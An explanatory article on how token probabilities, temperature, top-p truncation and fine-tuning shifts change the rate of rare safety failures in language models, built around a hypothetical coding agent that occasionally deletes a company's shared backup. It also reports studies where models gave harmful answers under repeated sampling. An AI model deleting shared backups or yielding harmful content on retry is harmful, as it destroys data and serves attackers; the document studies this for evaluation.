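# When small shifts in token probabilities matter for safety-relevant behavior

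## How token probabilities make up a model's behavior

A large language model writes text one small piece, called a token, at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Further training and rewording the prompt shift these probabilities, and a change in the software or hardware that runs the model can too. Most of these shifts are tiny and have no effect that a user would notice, but a few change how often a model does something dangerous.

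Suppose a company uses a coding agent, a language model that can read files and run commands on the company's servers. When the agent has to free up disk space, it almost always deletes old logs, but with probability 1 in 10,000 it deletes the backup that the whole company shares. The developer then fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a small set of examples) to make its code tidier. The fine-tuning happens to raise the log-odds of deleting the backup by 0.69, which doubles the rate to 2 in 10,000.

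Ordinary tests would usually miss this change. A developer who ran the decision 1,000 times would have a 90% chance of seeing no deletion before the fine-tune and an 82% chance after it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes the general problem: once a probability lies well below 1/n, a test of n samples almost always returns zero, so it can't distinguish one in ten billion from a vastly smaller probability. Over a million such decisions, though, the company should expect 200 lost backups instead of 100. A small team whose agent reaches the decision 300 times a year goes from a 3% yearly chance of losing its backup to a 6% chance, and may reasonably accept the increase. Whether a shift like this matters also depends on how a model's scores turn into actions.

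### From scores to probabilities

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary of tokens is fixed, and typically runs to tens or hundreds of thousands, according to Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from one run to the next. For each token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. (Statisticians use the same word for the log-odds, a different quantity.) A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

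pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, n is the vocabulary size, and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. Exponentiation makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one.

Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. The tokens' logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and their probabilities at three temperatures are as follows.

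| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The logits are the same in every column. A low temperature concentrates probability on the leading token and a high one spreads it out, so the probability of the least likely action here rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 13 without any change to the model. No temperature above zero brings that probability to exactly zero, because the softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some positive probability, however absurd the token would be in context (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*).

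Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all four scores above would leave the table unchanged. At temperature 1, a token whose logit is 0.69 higher than another's is about twice as likely, because exp(0.69) is about 2.

### Two logarithmic scales

Logarithms are convenient here because safety-relevant probabilities can be very small and the changes of interest are often multiplicative. The log-probability of an event is the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 has a log-probability of −0.69 nats, and a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a log-probability of −9.21 nats. Whatever the starting probability, adding 0.69 nats doubles it, adding 2.3 nats multiplies it by ten, and adding 0.1 nats increases it by about a tenth. At temperature 1, a token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant shared by every token in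 that context, so people who work with models often switch between the two without saying so.

An event with probability 0.64 cannot become twice as likely, but its log-odds can rise by any amount. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1−p). They are 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.2 for 0.9, and about −2.2 for 0.1. At temperature 1, if one token's logit rises and all the other logits stay the same, that token's log-odds rise by the same amount as its logit.

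For the support agent, raising the logit for denying the request by 0.69 nearly doubles that action's probability, from 1.9% to 3.8%. Raising the logit for looking up the order by 0.69 instead increases that action's probability from 64% to 78%. The shift in log-odds is the same in both cases, but the relative change in probability is much smaller for the likelier action because its probability was already closer to 100%.

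In the backup example, the log-odds of deletion rise from −9.21 to −8.52. For an event this rare, log-odds and log-probability agree to about one part in 100,000, so it makes no practical difference which a developer reports, although it does for common events.

### From tokens to texts

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. If the first token has probability 0.5, the second has probability 0.2 given the first, and the third has probability 0.1 given the first two, then the text has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum. Here, −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30 add up to −4.6, the logarithm of 0.01.

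Log-probabilities add across tokens, so tiny shifts can accumulate. Raising one token's log-probability by 0.01 nats makes that token about 1% more likely. Doing the same for each of 100 tokens adds a full nat and makes the text 2.7 times as likely. For the same reason, almost any particular long text is improbable, even the most likely one. A text of 100 tokens, each with a 90% chance of coming next, has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

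Partly for this reason, a safety evaluator seldom wants the probability of a single text. The coding agent can destroy the backup with a shell command, through a storage tool, or with a script that it writes and runs, and each method has many variants in spacing, file paths and comments. The harmful behavior is the set of all these texts, and its probability, the failure rate, is the sum of their probabilities. A judge, which can be a rule, a program, a person or another model, decides which texts belong to the set.

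Two recent papers define the quantity this way for a single fixed prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the elicitation probability, the chance that an output sampled for a given query shows the behavior. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it query-risk and includes the judge in the definition, as a function that returns 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other. The term "query-level failure rate" covers both definitions.

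Jones and colleagues studied requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. In some experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, and in others the share of sampled answers with useful instructions. Computing the probability of a specific sentence takes a single pass through the model, but that probability may be a poor guide to how often the model gives the same information in other words. Sampling many answers gives a better estimate of how often the model gives the information in any wording, but it takes far more compute.

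### A two-token example

Suppose the agent's vocabulary has only three tokens, "delete", "logs" and "backup", and every command is exactly two tokens long. The command language accepts the verb and its object in either order, so "delete backup" and "backup delete" both delete the backup. "Backup logs" copies the logs, which is harmless. Nine texts are possible, and the judge marks the two that delete the backup as failures.

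At the first step, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "delete", 0.099 to "logs" and 0.001 to "backup". The probabilities at the next step depend on which of these tokens is sampled. "Backup" has a probability of 0.0001 after "delete", and "delete" has a probability of 0.01 after "backup".

| Text | First token | Second token | Probability of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete logs | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.891 |
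| delete backup | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| backup delete | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

The two failing texts have a combined probability of 0.0001, the 1 in 10,000 from the running example. An evaluator who looked only for "delete backup" would count nine tenths of that probability.

If a fine-tune doubles the probability of "backup" after "delete" and changes nothing else, the probability of the first failing text rises to 0.00018, the second stays at 0.00001, and the failure rate becomes 1.9 in 10,000, slightly less than double. A change in one token's probability changes the failure rate by the same factor only when every failing text includes that token in that context. Other fine-tunes might make "delete backup" rarer and "backup delete" more common by the same amount, which would change the model's wording but not its failure rate. In the running example, the rise of 0.69 therefore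 refers to the log-odds of the action across all its wordings.

Real agents work the same way, but with longer texts. The software around the model parses the generated text as a tool call and executes it. Two calls may start with the same tokens and diverge at a single token. Hydari and Iqbal describe how the agent then gets a different result and continues from a different state.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

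After the model computes the probabilities, the software has to choose a token. Greedy decoding always chooses the most likely token. In the two-token example, it chooses "delete" and then "logs" every time, so the failure rate for this prompt is exactly zero both before and after the fine-tune. The increase from 0.0001 to 0.0002 doesn't change which token is most likely.

Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so "delete backup" and "backup delete" turn up in about 1 run in 10,000 before the fine-tune and 2 in 10,000 after. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, that practitioners mostly sample because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. If people will run a model with sampling, a greedy test can therefore miss the failure completely. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an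 openly available model with safety training. The greedy answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. Some sampling settings discard unlikely tokens before the draw, which can remove a rare failure, depending on the cutoff.

Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee safety either. It fixes the output for each prompt, but an agent receives many different prompts. For some of them, deleting the backup may be the most likely action, and a greedy agent would delete it every time it received one of those prompts. Wu and Hilton study this setting, in which the model is deterministic and only the input is random.

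### KL divergence

Developers often use a single number, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, to summarize how far a change has moved a model. It is the log-probability of an outcome under one distribution minus its log-probability under the other, averaged over samples from the first. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and its value depends on which one comes first. In a choice between two equally likely outcomes, a shift of 0.69 in log-odds moves the probabilities to about 67% and 33%. The KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.67) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.33), or about 0.06 nats. If the choice is instead between deleting the backup and leaving it alone, the same shift raises the probability of deletion from 1 to 2 in 10,000, and the KL divergence is 0.00003 nats, nearly 2,000 times smaller. Rare outcomes get very little weight in the average,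 so the rate of a rare failure can double while the KL divergence stays very small.

### When a small shift matters

Some small shifts matter because two options were almost equally likely. At an even split, raising the log-odds of one option by 0.69 changes the outcome in about 17 runs out of 100. Under greedy decoding, a much smaller shift can be enough. If "delete backup" trails the leading option by 0.01 in logits, raising its logit by 0.02 puts it ahead in every run of that prompt. But the greedy choice cannot change while the logits move relative to one another by less than the gap between the top two, as Wu and Xu (2026) prove in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*.

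A small shift can also matter when the model is far from undecided, if the unlikely outcome is serious enough. Raising the probability of a failure from 1 to 2 in 10,000 adds an average of one failure per 10,000 decisions. That doesn't matter if the failure is a misspelled code comment. But if it is a lost backup that costs the company $5 million, the fine-tune has raised the expected loss from $500 to $1,000 per decision, which is probably more than tidier code is worth.

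Finally, repetition or training can multiply the chance of a rare output. An attacker can retry a request until it works, a long-running agent can face the same decision thousands of times, and a training process can reinforce a rare output by rewarding it. For a single decision, the fine-tune raises the coding agent's chance of deleting the backup by one in 10,000. If the agent reaches that decision 10,000 times and the draws are independent, the chance that it deletes the backup at least once rises from 63% to 86%.

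## Defining the behavior and the sampling settings

The coding agent deletes the backup with probability 1 in 10,000, but that number means little unless the evaluator specifies what was measured. Here it is the probability per decision about what to delete, at one point in the agent's work, with sampling at temperature 1. If any of these conditions changes, or if the evaluator changes what counts as deleting the backup, the same model will have a different failure rate.

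### Units and prompts

Suppose the agent writes about 1,000 tokens per decision and makes five such decisions per run, and an engineer starts 20 runs a day. The agent then deletes the backup about once in 10 million tokens, once in 2,000 runs, or once in 100 working days for each engineer. A company deciding how often to copy its backup elsewhere needs the rate per day. A developer comparing two versions of the model is better off with the rate per decision, because the other rates also depend on how much the agent writes and how busy the engineers are. If the fine-tune made the agent write half as many tokens, the rate per token would double even if the agent made the same choices. For chatbots, the usual unit is one response.

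The prompts matter just as much. An agent that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting the backup at every decision point has the same average rate as one that deletes it 1 time in 100 in 1% of situations, such as when there are no old logs left, and never in the rest. The second agent is much easier to fix, but a test that always includes old logs would miss its failures. Small changes in wording can matter too. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a request, with no intent to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

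### The judge

The evaluator also has to decide whether the agent has failed if it issues the delete command and the file system refuses it. If the file system blocks half of all attempts, an agent that attempts a deletion in 1 of 10,000 decisions succeeds in only 1 of 20,000. The attempt rate is the better measure of the model, but the damage is better measured by how often deletions succeed.

A language model judge often gives a score, so someone has to choose a threshold. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or higher as harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, their rates of harmful answers would have been the same or higher.

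Judges with the same instructions can also differ a lot. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, had four language models judge the same set of answers and treated the majority verdict as correct. GPT-4o-mini caught 98% of the harmful answers, but 23% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 76%, with 5% false alarms among its flags. On these figures, an evaluator who used GPT-4o-mini would report a failure rate roughly 60% higher than one who used Gemini, for the same answers. (For rare failures, false alarms can swamp the real cases, a problem for the section on counting.)

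### Three ways to score a behavior

Jones and colleagues wanted to forecast how often models would give out dangerous information, and for that they needed failure rates for a very large number of prompts. They had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 chemical and biological substances, and they scored the answers in three ways. Jones and colleagues use chlorine gas as their example:

- They computed the probability of one exact sentence that names the ingredients.
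- They computed the probability of a keyword, the name of one ingredient, given the query and the beginning of that sentence.
- They sampled whole answers and counted the share that contained the keyword anywhere.

Scoring the exact sentence takes little compute but misses other wordings, while sampling catches many of them but takes much more compute. Scoring the keyword takes as little compute as scoring the exact sentence, and the keyword's probability is higher because the model is given the beginning of the sentence. The keyword's probability is therefore a realistic measure only if an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer, which some services allow.

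All three methods can go wrong in the two-token example, where the agent deletes the backup in 1 of 10,000 runs, with either "delete backup" or "backup delete". The probability of the exact text "delete backup" is only nine tenths of that failure rate. The probability of the keyword "delete" after "backup" is 1 in 100, a hundred times the failure rate, because the agent hardly ever starts a command with "backup". Sampling with a good judge gives the right rate, but the evaluator needs about 100,000 runs to see ten deletions. If the judge only looks for the word "backup", it flags at least 10.9 commands in 10,000, and over 90% of them are harmless, such as "backup logs".

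A sensible compromise is to use the probabilities, which take little compute, to find the prompts where the risk is highest, then to sample outputs for those prompts and have a judge read them.

### One greedy answer or 10,000 samples

Many safety tests take one greedy answer per prompt. Angell and colleagues found that, for Llama-3.1-8B, this method missed most of the requests that drew a harmful answer in 10,000 samples, and they found the same pattern in four other models. They sampled at temperature 1 and used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without any of the tricks attackers use to get around safety training.

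| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column shows roughly what share of requests have a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, since a request with exactly that rate has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000. The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore a share of requests, not of answers. Some of the gap may also come from the judge, which scored 10,000 answers per request and could have marked a harmless one as harmful.

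More sampling also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but to more requests with 1,000 samples each. This can happen when one model fails rarely on many requests and the other fails more often on a few. Which model is safer then depends partly on whether users ask once or keep trying.

Greedy decoding still makes sense for testing whether a change in the prompt changes the model's preferred answer, because it removes sampling noise. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a Bengali safety benchmark covering 18 models, uses temperature 0 to separate the model's decision from this noise. It cites earlier work in which changing only the decoding settings moved the safety rates of open models from near zero to over 95% on the same prompts. But when a product samples its answers, the noise is part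 of its behavior. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which compares decoding methods, greedy decoding hides every kind of harmful output that isn't the model's top choice.

### Seeds and temperature

Even a few samples can show that a model's refusals are unstable. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so a new seed gives a new draw. Another language model then labeled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

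Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests got more than one label across their 20 answers. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, which left only changes into or out of full compliance, the average share fell from 25% to 11%. Some topics also produced more varied labels than others. For Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed for 89% of the requests about copyrighted material and for none of those about self-harm, though there were only 15 self-harm requests.

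A single answer can misrepresent how a model usually responds to a request. Larsen treated the most common of Llama-3.1-8B's 20 labels for each request as correct and found that a randomly drawn answer had the wrong label for 7.5% of requests. When the temperature was fixed and the most common of five labels was treated as correct, the error rate was 1.3% under greedy decoding and 9.7% at temperature 1.0.

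Greedy tests are reliable only for measuring behavior under greedy decoding, although these figures make them look more reliable. The most common label is also a poor standard for safety, because a request can be labeled a refusal even when the model fully complies in 2 of 20 answers. That 10% failure rate is a thousand times the backup agent's. A failure that occurs in 1 of 10,000 answers would have only a 0.2% chance of appearing in a sample of 20.

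Responses are not perfectly repeatable at temperature 0 either. At that setting, 5% to 12% of requests still got more than one label, and Qwen 2.5 produced five identical texts for only 18% of requests, probably because of small rounding differences in the hardware. Some of the label changes came from the judge, which gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests for which Qwen's five answers were identical. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) also reports harmful responses at every temperature tested, including 0.

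Raising the temperature usually weakens refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took prompts that seven open models refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten answers to each. At temperature 1.0, between 3% and 17% of these prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. At 2.0, the range was 14.5% to 38%. Some of the prompts were harmless, so not all of these answers were failures.

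Raising the temperature does not always increase harmful output. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports more harmful output at temperature 0.7 than at 0 for Llama-based models, but no discernible difference for Mistral-based ones. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reports that attacks succeed more often at higher temperatures against most models, with large differences between models. In Larsen's data, full compliance was rarest at temperature 1.0, perhaps because more of the answers were incoherent. Sampling can also produce a refusal where greedy decoding would have produced an answer.

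Changing the temperature can have a very large effect on the probability of a rare action that depends on a single token. Suppose the agent chooses between two tokens, one of which leads to deletion. Dividing the logits by the temperature also divides the log-odds by it, so a deletion probability of 1 in 10,000 at temperature 1 becomes 1 in 100,000 at 0.8 and about 1 in 4.6 million at 0.6. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports default temperatures of 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 for llama.cpp (a widely used program for running open models), and 1.0 for the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs.

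### Cutting off the tail

Most software can also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. La Rosa describes the common methods. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's. The software then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. Developers use these methods because very unlikely tokens often derail a text, but the discarded tokens can include a dangerous action.

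Suppose an evaluator tests the two-token agent with top-p set to 0.95. At the first step, "delete" and "logs" have a combined probability of 0.999, so the software discards "backup". After "delete", the token "logs" alone has a probability of 0.99, so the software discards "backup" again. Neither failing text can occur, so the evaluator could run a million tests, before or after the fine-tune, and never see the agent delete a backup. A customer who runs the same model with top-p at 1, which discards nothing, would lose a backup about once in 10,000 decisions before the fine-tune and twice as often after it.

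Other cutoffs might not remove the failure. In a real vocabulary, "backup" could easily be among the 40 most likely tokens despite its low probability, in which case a top-k of 40 would keep it. Truncation also does little when the improbability builds up over several tokens. A text of four tokens, each with a probability of 10%, has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a top-p of 0.95 may keep all four. Scaling up the probabilities of the remaining tokens would then make the text up to 23% more likely.

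Two evaluators who report the same settings can run different tests, because the effect of top-p depends on whether the software applies it before or after the temperature. Take the customer-support agent from the previous section, at temperature 2 with top-p at 0.95. If the software applies the temperature first, all four actions remain possible, and the agent denies the request 7.9% of the time. If it applies top-p first, it discards denial, which has a probability of only 1.9% at that stage, and the agent never denies the request. La Rosa notes that llama.cpp truncates first by default. llama.cpp also sets default values for top-k (40), top-p (0.95) and min-p (0.05), so an evaluator who sets only the temperature may be truncating the distribution without knowing it.

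There is less evidence on how much truncation matters for safety in practice. Chen and colleagues varied temperature, top-p and top-k for two reasoning models that they had trained to refuse harmful requests. Attacks generally succeeded more often with less truncation, but temperature had a larger effect. On one of the two test sets, attacks succeeded much more often at temperatures above 0.8. These failures were fairly common, however, and truncation can matter far more for a rare failure that depends on a single unlikely token.

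### What to record

Prasad and Pal (2026) observe in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* that safety evaluations usually treat numerical precision and temperature as fixed implementation details, although companies routinely compress their models and raise the temperature. Another relevant setting is whether the model reasons before it answers. Chen and colleagues found that one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, failed to refuse 71% of the StrongREJECT requests when it wrote out its reasoning first, and 3% when it didn't.

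The safest choice is to test with the settings of the actual product. If customers can change those settings, the evaluator should also test without truncation and at the highest temperature that customers can choose. For the backup agent, the record might look like this:

| Setting | Entry for the backup test |
|---|---|
| Unit | One decision about which files to delete |
| Prompts | The full text the model receives, including standing instructions and tool descriptions; how the evaluator chose and weighted the situations |
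| Behavior | Any command that would delete the shared backup, even if the file system blocks it |
| Judge | A program that checks each command against the backup's location; for a model as judge, also its version, instructions, temperature and threshold |
| Model | Exact version, numerical precision, reasoning on or off |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0; top-p 1.0; top-k and min-p off; the order of the steps if any truncation is on |
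| Length limit | 2,000 tokens per decision, and how the judge treats outputs that the limit cuts short |
| Samples | Number per prompt, and the random seeds |
| Serving | Program and version, hardware, and number of requests processed together |

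## Converting a shift in log-probability into a change in failure rate

After fixing the judge and the sampling settings, an evaluator can compare two versions of a model. Comparing their token probabilities takes little compute, but comparing their rates of a rare failure may take hundreds of thousands of runs, so it would be useful to calculate the change in failure rate from the shift in probabilities. For a single decision, this takes only simple arithmetic. For whole texts, the result also depends on which texts the shift favors, and the size of the average shift is a poor guide to how much the rate of a rare failure changes.

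### A decision between two options

Suppose the agent either deletes the backup, with probability p, or leaves it alone. A fine-tune that raises the log-odds of deletion by δ multiplies the odds, p/(1−p), by exp(δ). The new probability is

p′ = p·exp(δ) / (1 − p + p·exp(δ))

In the running example δ is 0.69 and exp(δ) is 2, so p′ = 2p/(1 + p). The effect of this shift depends heavily on the starting probability:

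| Before | After | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 | 2.00 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 | 1.98 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 1.82 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.33 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 1.005 |

The absolute change is largest near a tie, and the relative change is largest when deletion is rare. Deletion can gain probability only from the other option. At 1 in 10,000 the other option holds nearly everything, so deletion can double without running short, but twice a tiny number is still tiny. At 90%, deletion has only ten percentage points left to gain. In terms of calculus, a small shift δ adds about p(1−p)δ to the probability, which peaks at p = 0.5, and about (1−p)δ to its logarithm, which is almost the full δ when p is near zero. (For a shift as large as 0.69, the biggest absolute gain comes slightly below the tie, from 41.4% to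 58.6%.)

An evaluator who can't run enough trials to measure the rare failure could instead measure the shift on a related choice, such as whether to delete old project folders. If the fine-tune moves the agent from 50% to 67% on that choice, a few hundred runs will show the change, which is a log-odds shift of 0.69, or a doubling of the odds. But to conclude that backup deletions have also doubled, the evaluator has to assume that the fine-tune shifted the log-odds of both choices by the same amount, which may not be true.

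A shift of 0.69 is also far too small to make deletion a normal outcome. Raising the probability of deletion from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 would take a log-odds increase of 9.21, or a little over 13 doublings of the odds.

### Bounds when every logit moves

A real fine-tune moves the logit of every token in the vocabulary at once. Adding the same number to all of them has no effect, so what matters is the largest change minus the smallest, which Wu and Xu call the span. If one token's logit rises by 0.3, another's falls by 0.2 and the rest move by amounts in between, the span is 0.5. For a single next-token distribution at temperature T, Wu and Xu prove that:

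- no token's probability rises or falls by a factor of more than exp(span/T);
- the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is at most tanh(span/4T), which is close to span/4T when the span is small;
- the KL divergence is at most span²/8T².

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the token probabilities. It also equals the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens.

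The first bound has a short proof. The softmax multiplies each token's old probability by exp(ε/T), where ε is the change in that token's logit, and then divides by the average of these multipliers, weighted by the old probabilities. This average lies between the smallest and largest multipliers, so the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one can't exceed the largest multiplier divided by the smallest, which is exp(span/T).

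By a similar argument, the odds of any set of tokens change by at most the same factor, so the second bound reduces to the two-option case. The largest absolute increase in probability that an odds factor of exp(span/T) can produce, over all starting probabilities, is tanh(span/(4T)). For a span of 0.69 at temperature 1, this maximum is 0.172, the rise from 41.4% to 58.6% mentioned above.

For a rare failure that hinges on one token, the first bound is far more useful than the second. If the span is 0.69, the failure probability at temperature 1 can at most double. A limit of 0.01 on total variation would let the failure probability rise from 0.01% to 1.01%, a hundredfold increase. Wu and Xu's bound on the change in expected reward, which they derive from total variation, has the same weakness. If losing the backup costs $5 million and nothing else matters, their bound allows a span of 0.69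 to raise the expected loss by up to $860,000 per decision, because the bound must also hold for an agent that was close to a tie. In the running example, the expected loss rises by $500.

All three bounds apply to a single token. Over a text of 200 tokens, the bound on the probability ratio becomes exp(200·span/T). At T = 1, even a span of 0.1 per token permits a factor of nearly 500 million, so the bound has no practical value for long outputs.

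### When the greedy token can change

The greedy token can't change while the span is smaller than the margin, which is the gap in logits between the leading token and the runner-up. In the worst case, the leader has the largest fall of any token and a rival has the largest rise, which closes the gap between them by the span. A cruder test is to check that no logit moves by more than half the margin.

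A span larger than the margin doesn't necessarily mean that the chosen token changes. The span covers the whole vocabulary, and the two tokens whose log-probabilities moved the most are usually not the two most likely tokens.

Rounding errors are a good test case because they change the logits without changing the weights. Most models run in one of two 16-bit number formats, FP16 and BF16. BF16 covers a wider range of magnitudes but keeps fewer digits, so its rounding errors are about eight times larger. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares the two formats on TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model, using 100 grade-school math problems. At the first generated token, switching formats moved a typical logit by about 0.026, while the top token's margin over the runner-up was 0.70 on average. The first token never changed. But these figures are averages, and the token could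 have changed on a prompt with a margin of 0.03. Ruling that out requires comparing the shift on each prompt with that prompt's own margin.

### Adding shifts over a text

Shifts in log-probability add up across the tokens of a text. If each of 200 tokens gains 0.01 nats, the text gains 2 nats and becomes exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times as likely. If half of the tokens gain 0.01 nats and the other half lose as much, the text's probability stays the same. If the signs of the shifts are random and independent, the total is typically about 0.01 × √200 ≈ 0.14 nats, which makes the text about 15% more or less likely.

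Whether the shifts add up or cancel depends on their cause. Fine-tuning an agent to act without asking for confirmation could plausibly favor the same kind of wording at many points in a text, and those shifts would add up. Shifts from rounding errors should mostly cancel because they don't consistently favor one kind of wording.

Reinforcement learning systems, which train a model by rewarding some of its outputs, make such shifts measurable because they usually generate text with one program and then recompute its probabilities with another, using the same weights. *Relax* (2026), which describes one of these systems, reports an average absolute difference of 0.0122 nats per token for Qwen3-4B in BF16, and 0.0016 in FP16. Over 200 tokens, differences of 0.0122 would change a text's probability by a factor of more than 11 if they all had the same sign, or about 1.2 if their signs were random.

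The differences grow with the length of the answer, even when they partly cancel. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a small reasoning model answer competition math problems and compared the probabilities that two such programs gave to each whole answer. In BF16, the mismatch was larger for longer answers. Switching to FP16 made it about 24 times smaller.

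Fine-tuning can't make every text more likely, since the probabilities must sum to one. If it makes a group of texts 7.4 times as likely, that group can have had at most 1/7.4 of the probability, or 13.5%, beforehand. This limit doesn't matter for rare failures. But a failure usually has many wordings, and some may become more likely while others become less likely, so the evaluator needs a way to combine their shifts.

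### The slope of the failure rate

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give an exact rule for doing this. They use a dial, α, that turns one version of a model gradually into another. Suppose that α = 0 is the model before the fine-tune and α = 1 is the model after it. Let s(u|h) be the shift of token u after the preceding text h, meaning its log-probability after the fine-tune minus its log-probability before. At any setting of the dial,

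log p_α(u|h) = log p₀(u|h) + α·s(u|h) − log Z_α(h)

where Z_α(h) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one.

The failure rate P(α) is the sum of p_α(y) over all failing texts y. Let g(y) be the slope of log p_α(y), that is, how fast the log-probability of the text rises as the dial turns. The slope of any positive quantity equals the quantity times the slope of its logarithm, so the slope of the failure rate is

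P′(α) = Σ p_α(y)·g(y), summed over failing texts.

Dividing both sides by P(α) turns the left side into the slope of log P(α):

P′(α)/P(α) = Σ [p_α(y)/P(α)]·g(y)

The fraction in brackets is the probability that the model wrote text y, given that it failed. The slope of the log failure rate is therefore the average of g(y) over failing texts, weighted by this probability.

It remains to find g(y) for a single text. The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, and differentiating the first formula gives, for each token, its shift minus the slope of log Z. That second slope turns out to be the average shift of all the tokens that could have come next, weighted by their current probabilities. So

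g(y) = Σ [shift of the token − average shift of all candidates at that point], summed over the tokens of y.

The subtraction is needed because a token gains probability only if its logit rises more than those of its alternatives do on average. In an even choice where one option's logit rises by 0.69 and the other's does not change, the average shift is 0.35, and the favored option's slope is 0.69 − 0.35, or about 0.35. This matches the two-option formula, (1−p)δ.

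The two-token agent can fail with either of two texts, "delete backup", which accounts for nine tenths of its failures, and "backup delete", which accounts for the other tenth. If the fine-tune doubles the probability of "backup" after "delete" and changes nothing else, g is 0.693 for the first text and 0 for the second, so the rule gives a slope of 0.9 × 0.693 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.624. Extrapolating that slope from α = 0 to α = 1 predicts that the failure rate grows by a factor of exp(0.624) = 1.87, while the true factor is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9.

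The prediction is slightly low because the slope rises from 0.62 to 0.66 as "delete backup" makes up a growing share of the failures. Reichherzer and colleagues also derive the rate at which the slope changes, which is the variance of g among failing texts minus the average over failing texts of the token-by-token variances of the shift. The first term raises the slope because the texts that gain the most come to dominate the failures, while the second lowers it because a token that is already close to certain can't become much more likely. For a rare failure with a single short wording, both terms are close to zero and the log failure rate is almost a straight line in α. For a common failure, the line has to flatten because no rate can exceed 100%.

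The rule requires the judge and the set of prompts to stay fixed while the dial turns, and it assumes that each text's probability changes smoothly. A top-p cutoff can break this assumption by abruptly adding or removing a token. The rule also needs examples of failing texts, which are hard to find when failures are rare. The section "Estimating failures too rare to count" explains an estimation method that Reichherzer and colleagues developed for this problem.

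### What an average shift can hide

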